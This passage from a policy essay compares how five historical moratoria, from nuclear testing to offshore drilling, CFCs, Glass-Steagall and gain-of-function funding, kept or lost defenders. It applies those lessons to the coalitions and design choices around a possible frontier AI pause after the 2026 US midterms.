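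The laboratories have less reason to fight for the moratorium than the 1993 bargain suggests, because they can expect money either way. While the administration was considering tests, the House Armed Services Committee voted to authorise $32.76 billion for their parent agency, almost $7 billion more than the year before (Defense Daily's *Fiscal ‘27 NDAA Advances Out Of HASC*). The programme also kept testing possible. Government policy requires that the country be able to explode a weapon within 36 months of a president's order, and the subcritical experiments keep the staff needed for a test in practice. The ban produced little lock-in because the government was paying the losers to keep their equipment and skills.

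The United States also has a strategic reason not to test. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that new tests would help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has far more test data and better computers. Other countries' behaviour also suggests that money for American laboratories explains only part of the restraint. Russia, China, Britain and France had all stopped acknowledged tests by the end of 1996, and India and Pakistan stopped after 1998. *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* (Spaulding, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the world had gone longer without a known nuclear explosion than at any time since 1945.

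### A drilling ban that needed a vote every year

In 1981 Congress blocked the sale of oil and gas leases off northern California through the yearly spending bill for the Interior Department, which manages drilling in federal waters. Almost every member of Congress from California supported the ban, and President Reagan signed the bill, according to *Chronology of Moratoria on Offshore Drilling*. Congress later extended the ban to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts.

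Oil companies lost access to the seabed. Residents and tourism businesses gained protection from spills. Because they were concentrated along particular coasts, they could easily find one another and press their representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf* lists the threat to coastal tourism among supporters' main arguments. Drivers may have paid slightly more for petrol, but few would have connected the price to a clause in a spending bill.

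Congress had worded the drilling ban very differently from the nuclear test amendment. The text of the test amendment in the Congressional Record limits spending in 1993 "or for any other fiscal year", so it needed no renewal. The drilling ban covered one year's money. If a ban like this has a 97 per cent chance of renewal each year, its chance of surviving 26 renewals in a row is

0.97^26 ≈ 0.45

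or slightly worse than even. Presidents added a second barrier. George H. W. Bush ordered a separate ban in 1990, and Clinton extended it to 2012.

Petrol rose above $4 a gallon in the summer of 2008. In June President George W. Bush called for an end to both the congressional and presidential bans on offshore drilling and said that Congress should act first, but in July he lifted the presidential ban without waiting. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Moratorium on Offshore Drilling in the Outer Continental Shelf* pointed out that the restrictions dated from a time when petrol cost little more than $1. It added that Congress could let the restrictions lapse and did not need to pass a new drilling law.

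The US moratoria on offshore oil and gas development lapsed on 30 September 2008, after 26 years of renewals (Hagerty 2010, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*). The Senate voted 78 to 12 for the spending bill that left them out (JURIST 2008, *US Senate approves expiration of moratorium on offshore oil drilling*). That margin overstates the support for drilling, because the same bill kept the government open and paid for disaster relief.

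New offshore fields take years to develop, so ending the ban could do little for drivers that summer. But the rise in petrol prices had given millions of people a reason to care about a policy they had previously ignored. The price then fell almost as quickly as it had risen, and was below $2 by December. If the ban had come up for renewal three months later, its defenders might have saved it.

The eastern Gulf of Mexico, off Florida, shows how much the yearly deadline mattered. In 2006 Congress closed most of this area until June 2022. That part stayed closed when the yearly ban lapsed in 2008, because opponents would have needed a new law to open it. Florida's importance in presidential elections may also have protected it, but the state had been just as important to the yearly ban, which lapsed anyway.

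Coastal opposition to offshore drilling continued after the ban ended. In March 2010 the Obama administration announced plans to allow drilling off part of the Atlantic coast. A month later an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf, and by the end of the year the administration had dropped the plans.

### The Montreal Protocol and the makers of substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the main CFCs by half. They soon tightened this to a ban, which took effect in richer countries in 1996.

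The costs fell first on a few chemical companies. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation since the 1970s and belonged to an industry alliance founded in 1980 to oppose it. In 1986 the alliance accepted the idea of international limits, and in March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

The economics of substitutes made it easier for DuPont to change sides. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and many rivals could make them. Substitutes were harder to develop and would sell at higher prices, but customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were still available, so a ban would create the market for them.

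Profit explains why DuPont kept supporting the ban better than it explains why the company changed sides in the first place. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and had no finished product. It also had reason to fear that the United States would restrict CFCs alone and leave European producers free to sell them. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and evidence soon linked it to CFCs. By 1988 stricter rules were likely whatever DuPont did.

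Once companies had built plants to make CFC substitutes, they would have lost money if CFCs returned. In 1995 House Republicans proposed bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out, but the bills failed. Either change would have rewarded the companies slowest to convert.

The treaty had other protections. Members agreed to restrict CFC trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive. Developing countries received later deadlines and, from 1990, money to help their factories convert. Governments could also tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covered, without ratifying a new treaty, while the American sulphur dioxide law had no such flexibility.

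Companies that made substitutes defended their own products as well as the ban. HCFCs, an early group of substitutes, also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did, and manufacturers wanted many years to recover their investment before HCFCs were banned too. Another group, HFCs, did not damage the ozone layer but trapped heat in the atmosphere. By the time governments agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs, American companies had newer chemicals to sell, and they supported the agreement. The Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. At each stage some companies could profit from the next restriction, which helps explain why the treaty grew stricter.

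### Glass-Steagall and its rival industries

In 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, Congress barred commercial banks from most of the securities business. A bank that took deposits could no longer underwrite shares, that is, buy them from a company to resell to investors. Other laws kept banks out of most insurance. These restrictions protected securities firms and insurance agents from large competitors. Depositors may have gained a safer system, but they had no comparable lobby.

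Each side therefore had wealthy, permanent organisations, and for decades they blocked each other. In 1995 securities firms and insurers helped to defeat a bill to give banks more freedom, even though the president, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the heads of both congressional banking committees wanted banks to have it. The finance industry supplied about a fifth of the money that American political action committees gave to candidates, and most of it was spent on disputes among banks, insurers and securities firms. Legislators on the House banking committee each tended to take money mainly from one of these three groups.

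While Congress was deadlocked, regulators weakened the law. From the early 1960s they let banks, and especially companies affiliated with banks, into more and more of the securities business, according to an archived encyclopaedia entry, *Glass–Steagall Act*. By 1998 the Federal Reserve interpreted the law loosely enough for Citibank to join the same group as Salomon Smith Barney, one of the largest American securities firms.

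New products also reduced the value of what the defenders were protecting. In the 1970s investment companies began offering accounts that competed with bank deposits. Large borrowers could sell debt directly to investors instead of borrowing from a bank. Creative destruction, which had given airlines a stake in deregulation, worked against Glass-Steagall.

Insurers lost in the courts. In 1986 a federal regulator allowed national banks to sell any kind of insurance from offices in small towns, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1993. The Supreme Court then let banks sell annuities and ruled that states could not stop the small-town sales. Insurance agents could no longer expect to keep banks out of insurance by suing them.

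Some of the old defenders now had more to gain from repeal. Salomon Smith Barney belonged to the insurance group Travelers, which merged with Citibank's parent company in 1998. Under the existing rules, the new company would have had to sell its insurance underwriting business within a few years. The final bill gave small banks, which had feared larger rivals, access to cheap loans.

Clinton signed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act in November 1999. Its sponsor, Senator Phil Gramm, argued that the old division between banks and securities firms was costly and inefficient, and the American Bankers Association supported him, according to the SEC Historical Society. Heritage Foundation's *The Glass–Steagall Act* objects to calling this a repeal, because the new law removed only two sections and left other limits on banks in place. But those two sections had kept banks and securities firms from belonging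 to the same group, the barrier the industries had fought over.

The securities firms and insurance agents had defended the separation for their own reasons, so any benefit to depositors depended on those reasons lasting. When the reasons disappeared, no group of similar strength took over the defense.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The disputed kind makes a virus more deadly or more infectious to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011, two teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. After several accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House suspended funding for new research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals.

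The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later made exceptions for ten of them. The affected virologists were few, but they belonged to an established profession and could argue that their work helped governments prepare vaccines. The pause's supporters were mainly scientists and biosecurity specialists who considered the experiments too risky. The pause gave them no money and no permanent institution. Everyone else gained a small, invisible reduction in the risk of a pandemic.

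The government had always intended to end the pause once it had better rules. In December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals to create or use especially dangerous viruses, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The pause had served its stated purpose, but the department reviewed only a handful of projects over the next few years, and critics complained that risky work could easily fall outside its definition of such viruses.

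The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute. Many Republicans suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, which had received some American research money. The virus's origin remains unresolved. In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight. The order also suspended such funding elsewhere until the White House wrote a new policy, and NIH suspended dozens of projects. The policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September without it.

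The supporters of the earlier pause could not have brought about the second one alone. The pandemic had turned a technical argument among scientists into a partisan issue, which gave the second pause much stronger political support. But it still depends on a president's order, which a successor could revoke as easily as it was signed.

### The five bans compared

| Ban | Who lost | Who gained from keeping it | What it gave its defenders | What happened under pressure |
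|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, from 1992 | Weapons laboratories and the armed forces | The public, and later the laboratories | A well-funded research programme, agreed after the ban | The legal ban probably ended in 1998, but presidents kept the moratorium. Officials were preparing for possible tests in 2026. |
| Offshore drilling, 1981–2008 | Oil and gas companies | Coastal residents and tourism businesses | Protection for one year at a time | Congress let it lapse when fuel prices rose. |
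| CFCs, from 1987 | Producers and users of CFCs | The public and makers of substitutes | A market for substitutes | Governments made it stricter. |
| Combined banking and securities business, 1933–1999 | Commercial banks | Securities firms, with insurance agents protected by related laws | Protection from competition | Regulators weakened it, and Congress repealed the main barrier after the defenders' interests changed. |
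| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | A small number of virologists | The public | No money or permanent institution | A review procedure replaced it, and a new pause began in 2025. |

The three bans that lasted longest all had defenders with money at stake, at least for part of their history. For that support to last, the defenders had to keep a financial stake in the ban as the market changed. Securities firms lost theirs, while chemical companies gained new ones as they developed new products.

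Organised defenders could still lose if the law required them to win frequent votes. Coastal groups needed a majority every year, and one bad summer was enough to defeat them. Supporters of the test moratorium had an easier task even after the legal ban ended, because no test would take place unless a president ordered it and the laboratories spent months or years preparing it.

### Other explanations

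These five cases differ in many ways besides the strength of their defenders. When the United States stopped nuclear testing, the Cold War had just ended and new weapons seemed less urgent. An earlier moratorium began in 1958 and collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. American laboratories had no comparable programme to replace testing then, but relations between the two countries were also far worse. Either difference could explain why the later moratorium lasted longer.

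Treaty law matters most in the case of CFCs. A country that banned them on its own would have put its manufacturers at a disadvantage, and the treaty's trade restrictions reduced that problem. Technology also helped, because chemists found workable substitutes within a few years. Without them, the same companies would probably have continued to oppose the ban. In banking, technology made the law harder to maintain.

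Other cases could also have given a different impression. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and it ended the following year after scientists agreed on safety rules. That resembles the gain-of-function pause. But in March 2011, after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months. They never reopened, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. Germany's antinuclear movement was decades old by then, so the shutdown had defenders from the start.

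The comparison between the two drilling bans is stronger evidence because it holds the industry, the year and the fuel price constant. It supports the narrow conclusion that a ban is more likely to last when its opponents need a new law to end it. The evidence that compensation protects a ban is weaker. The test moratorium is an unusual case because the government was the laboratories' main customer and could replace testing with other paid work. Doing the same for AI companies would be much harder, because they earn their money from the public and other businesses.

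## Evidence on AI: who would pay for a pause and who has organised so far

Congress has not passed a frontier AI pause, so nobody can yet observe who would defend one. But during 2026 American companies, investors, laboratory employees and voters took sides on related questions, such as who should test new AI systems and where data centres may go. Their actions give some idea of the coalitions that would fight over a pause. Claims about how they would behave under a pause are inferences from their interests and the history of other laws.

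### Proposals to stop or slow development

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

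The leading companies passed 10²⁵ operations some years ago, so the bill would stop companies from updating products that customers already use, as well as from building systems more capable than today's. Legislators often weaken a regulatory law by underfunding its agency. Because of this bill's unusual condition for ending the pause, however, a Congress that refused to staff the department would prolong the pause, though it would also leave fewer people to enforce it.

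*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when the new Congress meets, according to *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026). He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a separate bill to halt construction of AI data centres, which would restrict the industry's equipment instead of its models.

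The industry's own proposals are milder. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants Congress to require outside testing and to block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safety measures improve. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one.

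On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, wrote that companies should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes their argument that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from losing ground to competitors. If Congress enacted this requirement and no company could meet it, the law would temporarily cap capability. But neither company has asked for a halt that would continue after it met the standard.

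### Who would bear the costs

AI developers would have the most obvious losses from a pause. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and part of that value presumably depends on investors expecting better models. Anthropic began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial share sale on record. Its shareholders now include index funds, so savers who never chose to invest in AI would also lose some money in a pause.

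Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* explains why this is poor evidence that investors welcome slower development. MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Anthropic had also warned investors in October that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Investors who are not worried by a six-week delay might still react badly to an open-ended one.

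Suppliers have committed far more money to buildings and equipment. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026 (Levy 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*). A pause would reduce demand for the largest training runs, and the owners would probably cancel some expansion. The buildings would keep some value, since companies also need computers to run the models they already sell. Construction workers would lose some work and local governments some tax revenue. President Trump emphasises these jobs and taxes when he defends data centres.

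Chipmakers already know how to lobby. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spent months persuading the Trump administration to allow sales of its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. When Huang resigned in a scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed the company's board to reinstate him, and it did. But the episode also strengthened support in both parties for tighter export controls, and Democrats have promised to investigate.

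Companies that use AI heavily would lose future improvements. They might not miss these much, just as voters seldom notice a benefit that never arrives. A ban on fine-tuning would affect the companies sooner, because they could no longer adapt a covered model to their own work.

### Political money on both sides

The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, appeared in August 2025. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its main backers have included Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, started a few months later. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit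 on condition that the money did not go to elections.

The published totals cover different groups and periods. The Campaign Legal Center's figure of over $180 million includes Anthropic's giving, so it overstates what the opponents of regulation received. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) uses the October filings to report what Leading the Future had spent before the last weeks of the campaign. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives post-election totals for both networks.

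| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups, published 29 September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $28.4 million | Spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates up to mid-October | Hashim and Irwin |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in the primaries, published 29 October | Sledge |
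| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending, published after the election | NDTV Profit |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending by its own count, published after the election | NDTV Profit |

Both networks pulled back after the primaries, so the two post-election totals seem high compared with the filings. They may include items other than direct spending on candidates. Even so, the side that wanted stricter rules had about as much money as the side that did not, which one would not expect from Olson's logic.

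This is largely because the money on both sides came from the same industry. Public First could raise large sums because some people who had become rich from AI wanted the government to regulate it. Its best-known donor opposes a pause, so its budget is weak evidence of how much a campaign for one could raise.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future lost financial support after his defeat. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million. Another large donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the group, which reported no new donations from July through September. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, later called for "aggressive federal regulation"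 of AI companies.

Leading the Future's record shows that campaign spending does not always buy goodwill. Of the 48 candidates it backed, 41 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, but many of the 41 were running in safe seats. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. It also spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

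Opponents of a law can still succeed with far less support than its advocates need. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56. The group intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Two-thirds of voters thought that AI would do society more harm than good. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts 40 victories for data-centre restrictions in 41 local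 ballot measures, and more than 500 local bans or moratoria before the election.

These results do not show that AI decided the election. Voters gave more weight to the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. When a party wins by a wide margin, many of its candidates also win regardless of their views on AI.

Two widely shared tallies have this weakness. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to the AI industry. But Republicans in general were friendlier to data centres than Democrats were. To tell whether those records lost anyone a seat, one would need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

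In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calculated that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called. Shortly before the election, however, Sledge found that AI groups had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, while a cryptocurrency group spent $55 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. White's count therefore mostly measures how cryptocurrency money performed.

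Opposition to data centres is also different from support for a pause. Ranchers and environmental groups jointly opposed data centres over water, pollution and farmland, and other residents blamed the centres for higher electricity prices. These opponents get what they want if the developer builds in another state, but the company can train the same model there. A frontier AI pause might not affect the local disputes, because companies would still want data centres to run existing models.

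Opposition to data centres overlaps somewhat with opposition to AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Data centres are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, so residents may be objecting to the technology as well as the building. But a poll about a local site cannot measure how many of them would accept slower medical research, or a risk of falling behind China, to stop more capable models.

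People who live near data-centre sites could defend a construction moratorium as persistently as coastal residents defended the offshore drilling ban, but they would have less reason to defend a limit on training.

### Who might defend a pause

Safety groups have begun to raise money of their own, alongside Public First. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two congressional candidates, both of whom lost, and has promised to oppose others with industry backing. A newer group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending in October. These groups could attack legislators who voted to end a pause, as environmental groups attacked the "Dirty Dozen". The safety groups depend on donors, many of whose fortunes depend on AI.

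Some laboratory employees have gone further than their employers. Several current employees at leading companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was speaking for himself. Their colleagues' protest over Brockman's giving cost Leading the Future $25 million. Employees also know what their companies are training, which could make them valuable witnesses if a company broke the law. But many own shares that could lose value in a pause, and a few endorsements are weak evidence of what most employees want.

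A company can also give its staff a reason to accept slower development. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to security, monitoring and other safety work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. This resembles the work that led the American nuclear laboratories to accept the test moratorium, except that Anthropic has to pay for it by selling AI.

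Auditors and evaluators are the most likely source of a paid constituency. New audit duties in Illinois and California create work for them. Representative Lori Trahan is revising a federal bill to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Amodei wants licensed organisations to test models, and he wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

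An audit firm might not defend a complete halt, though, because most of its work would come from companies that continued to develop new models, and a long halt could reduce its income. It would have more reason to defend a ceiling that required frequent inspections, or a system that let companies resume work after passing a test. Makers of pollution-control equipment similarly benefited from the regulation of coal plants but would have lost that business if the plants had closed.

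The leading laboratories' competitors might also help to keep a pause in place. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam argues that Amodei's rules would let the established laboratories write the terms and shut out newcomers. A waiting period or an expensive audit could have that effect. A fixed ceiling on capability could instead help companies that are behind, because the leaders would have to stop while everyone below the ceiling caught up. Amodei says that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A lagging laboratory might therefore support the ceiling for only a few months, unless it made money from cheaper systems that a more capable model would have displaced.

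Google and Amazon have shown no sign of slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and the day after Amodei's essay, Amazon introduced a model that anyone can download. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's own delay is hard to verify because the company set both the original date and the standard for resuming. The blogger thezvi considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and thinks the company's effort to lead by example encourages others to race.

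The table shows what each group had done by early December 2026 and, in the last column, an inference about what it might do if a pause became law.

| Group | What it had done | What it might do under a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Paid for both sides of the argument over regulation and proposed conditional limits | Seek exceptions, a higher ceiling or an early end |
| Investors | Funded Leading the Future and bought newly listed shares | Press for repeal, or move money into permitted products |
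| Chip and data-centre firms | Lobbied on exports and committed hundreds of billions of dollars to construction | Oppose the pause, less strongly if existing models kept their equipment busy |
| Heavy users | Left most of the lobbying to developers and investors | Complain if they could not update their products |
| Safety groups | Funded candidates who favour regulation | Campaign against repeal for as long as donors paid |
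| Laboratory staff | Endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill in small numbers and protested against Brockman's giving | Report violations, or join the opposition if their jobs were at risk |
| Auditors and evaluators | Examined companies' systems, partly by invitation | Defend inspections, but perhaps not a complete halt |
| Data-centre opponents | Won hundreds of local restrictions | Stay out unless the pause also limited construction |
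| Worried workers | Told pollsters about their fears and voted | Defend it if unions came to see it as job protection |
| Developers behind the leaders | Continued to release models | Support a ceiling until they reached it |

### A race between regulators and the industry

Most of the groups that would lose from a pause will have more to lose with each year of growth. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) offers a theory of how an industry's growth can make a new technology harder to regulate. When a technology is mature, a government can impose good rules before an industry becomes powerful, but when it is new, the government does not yet know what the good rules are and learns mainly by watching people use it. The industry grows in the meantime, and by the time regulators know what to do, companies may be strong enough to stop them.

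Callander lists four things that convert size in the market into political power: the number of votes in the industry and its supply chain, public sympathy for it, its money, and whether its voters live where they can affect elections. Established companies can also use that power against competitors by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own products. Le Pogam's complaint is an example of what Callander fears.

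A pause would affect both sides of the race. Suppose that regulators need five more years to learn which rules work, and that the industry needs four to become strong enough to block them. If a pause stopped both processes for two years, the industry would still finish a year ahead. Now let *a* be the speed of learning during the pause, as a share of its normal speed, and *b* the speed at which the industry's political power grows. A pause of *d* years gains regulators

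(*a* − *b*) × *d*

years on the industry. If learning continued at 75 per cent of its normal speed and political power grew at 25 per cent, a two-year pause would gain them one year, and the two sides would finish together. If power grew faster than knowledge, the pause would leave regulators further behind.

Callander does not analyse a pause, and nobody has measured either speed. Researchers could still study existing models, and more people would be using them, so learning could continue. But regulators could not observe the dangers of systems that nobody had built. The companies would also keep their revenue from current products and hire lobbyists, and the pause would give them a new reason to lobby. A pause that left the industry free to expand its sales could improve the regulators' position only slightly, or worsen it.

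The 2026 elections complicate the theory. As the industry grew, its power rose on one of Callander's four measures, money, but fell on another, public sympathy, because data centres spread into towns where residents did not want them. One bad election for the industry does not show that this pattern will last, and Callander cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 campaign.

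He suggests two ways to help regulators. Congress could give authority to an independent agency, which a later majority would find harder to interfere with, and preferably a new one with no ties to the industry. Or the law could keep different sources of political power in separate companies, for example by dividing the firms with the most money from those with the most employees and a more appealing message. A divided industry would lobby against itself and reveal information as it did so. Leading the Future and Public First already do some of this, but their quarrel depends on a few donors' beliefs and could end if those change. Giving authority to an agency faces resistance in Congress, where some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI that would take part of their jurisdiction.

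### Where a pause now belongs in Wilson's scheme

The broader argument over AI regulation has become interest-group politics. Both sides have permanent organisations, professional staff and tens of millions of dollars, and the outcome affects the competitive position of identifiable companies. Fights over data centres are no longer entrepreneurial politics either, because residents near a proposed site are as easy to organise as its developer.

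A binding pause still fits Wilson's entrepreneurial cell better than any other, though less neatly than it first seemed to. Its benefits are diffuse, and its main sponsors are politicians who claim to act for everyone. Many of the wealthy groups that favour regulation would not support a pause, and the employees who have endorsed one are acting against their financial interest.

Who bears the costs of a pause and who benefits from it could still change. Share ownership is spreading the costs more widely, and if voters came to see those costs as their own, the people who now object to data centres might become divided over a pause. Auditors or lagging competitors would have a financial reason to defend a pause only if the law gave them benefits they could lose. So far, the proposals that would benefit them would let development continue under supervision.

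## Design features that could give an AI pause lasting defenders

Airline deregulation created its own defenders by letting airlines make investments that depended on it. A frontier AI pause would stop companies from investing in the activity it covered, and the companies with the most money and expertise would gain if it ended. What they stood to gain might grow every year, as their researchers thought of improvements they could not legally try.

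A pause would therefore need other defenders, such as companies that do well in the market it leaves open, or people who earn their living by enforcing it. Six design features might help create them. No government has tried these features in an AI pause, so the predictions below are inferences from other laws, bills before Congress and what each group stands to gain or lose.

For a leading developer, the yearly gain from repeal would be roughly

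G = N − D − R − S

where N is the profit from new, more capable models, D is the profit those models would take from products the company already sells, R is the yearly cost of returning to frontier work, and S is any support the company would forfeit. Under a simple prohibition S is zero, and a company that expects early repeal will keep its teams ready so that R stays small. Better design could increase D, R and S, or strengthen the groups on the other side.

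### A ceiling that binds every rival

A halt on all large training runs stops leading and trailing companies alike. A cap at the level of the best existing models would instead give the trailing companies time to catch up.

The leading developer's rivals could gain a lot from a ceiling. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, explains that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the leader released a new model every six months and its rivals took four months to match each one, the leader would have the best product for eight months of every year. Under a ceiling, it would keep its lead for four more months and then lose it for as long as the ceiling lasted.

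The followers' support could disappear once they had caught up, so the more lasting allies would probably be companies that sell cheap, specialised systems.

The level of the ceiling also determines who gains from it. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders and Casar bill is low enough that it would probably stop many followers too. In the House version, according to The Standard, the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. A separate bill from Senator Josh Hawley starts at 10²⁶ operations and requires a joint resolution of Congress before a new definition can take effect.

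An adjustable threshold can be lowered as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, after three years a company could achieve with 10²⁵ operations what had once taken eight times as many. But a secretary who sympathised with the industry could also raise the threshold without a vote. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the secretary lower the threshold alone but requiring congressional approval to raise it.

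An American ceiling would not bind companies in other countries. If a Chinese developer exceeded it, leading and trailing American developers would both demand repeal, and no American auditor or safety group could force the Chinese company back under it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements.

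The U.S. Senate bill to halt data-centre construction, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would go further by banning exports of chips and other hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. The Montreal Protocol used similar trade restrictions, but most of the main producers had joined the treaty. If the United States alone banned exports, American chipmakers would also lose foreign customers, which would give a powerful group another reason to fight the pause.

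In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, an analyst of international AI policy, doubts that export controls would be enough. He expects that supply chains would gradually move, countries would pool the chips they already had, and any country outside the agreement could attract the displaced investment. He also thinks the United States has too little influence over its allies and China to create an international institution quickly. Domestic defenders could therefore keep an American pause in force while more dangerous systems appeared elsewhere, so each participating country would need its own defenders.

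A wider agreement might soften the leading AI companies' opposition, because a company loses less from stopping if its rivals have to stop too. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill quote Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, and attribute a similar view to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met, and Amodei has since argued against a pause.

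### A regulator with no duty to promote the industry

A dedicated agency gives a pause defenders inside government who have a budget, expert staff and a reason to answer the industry's arguments. It also makes responsibility clear, which matters because, as Callander warns, companies can look for the friendliest agency when several have overlapping authority.

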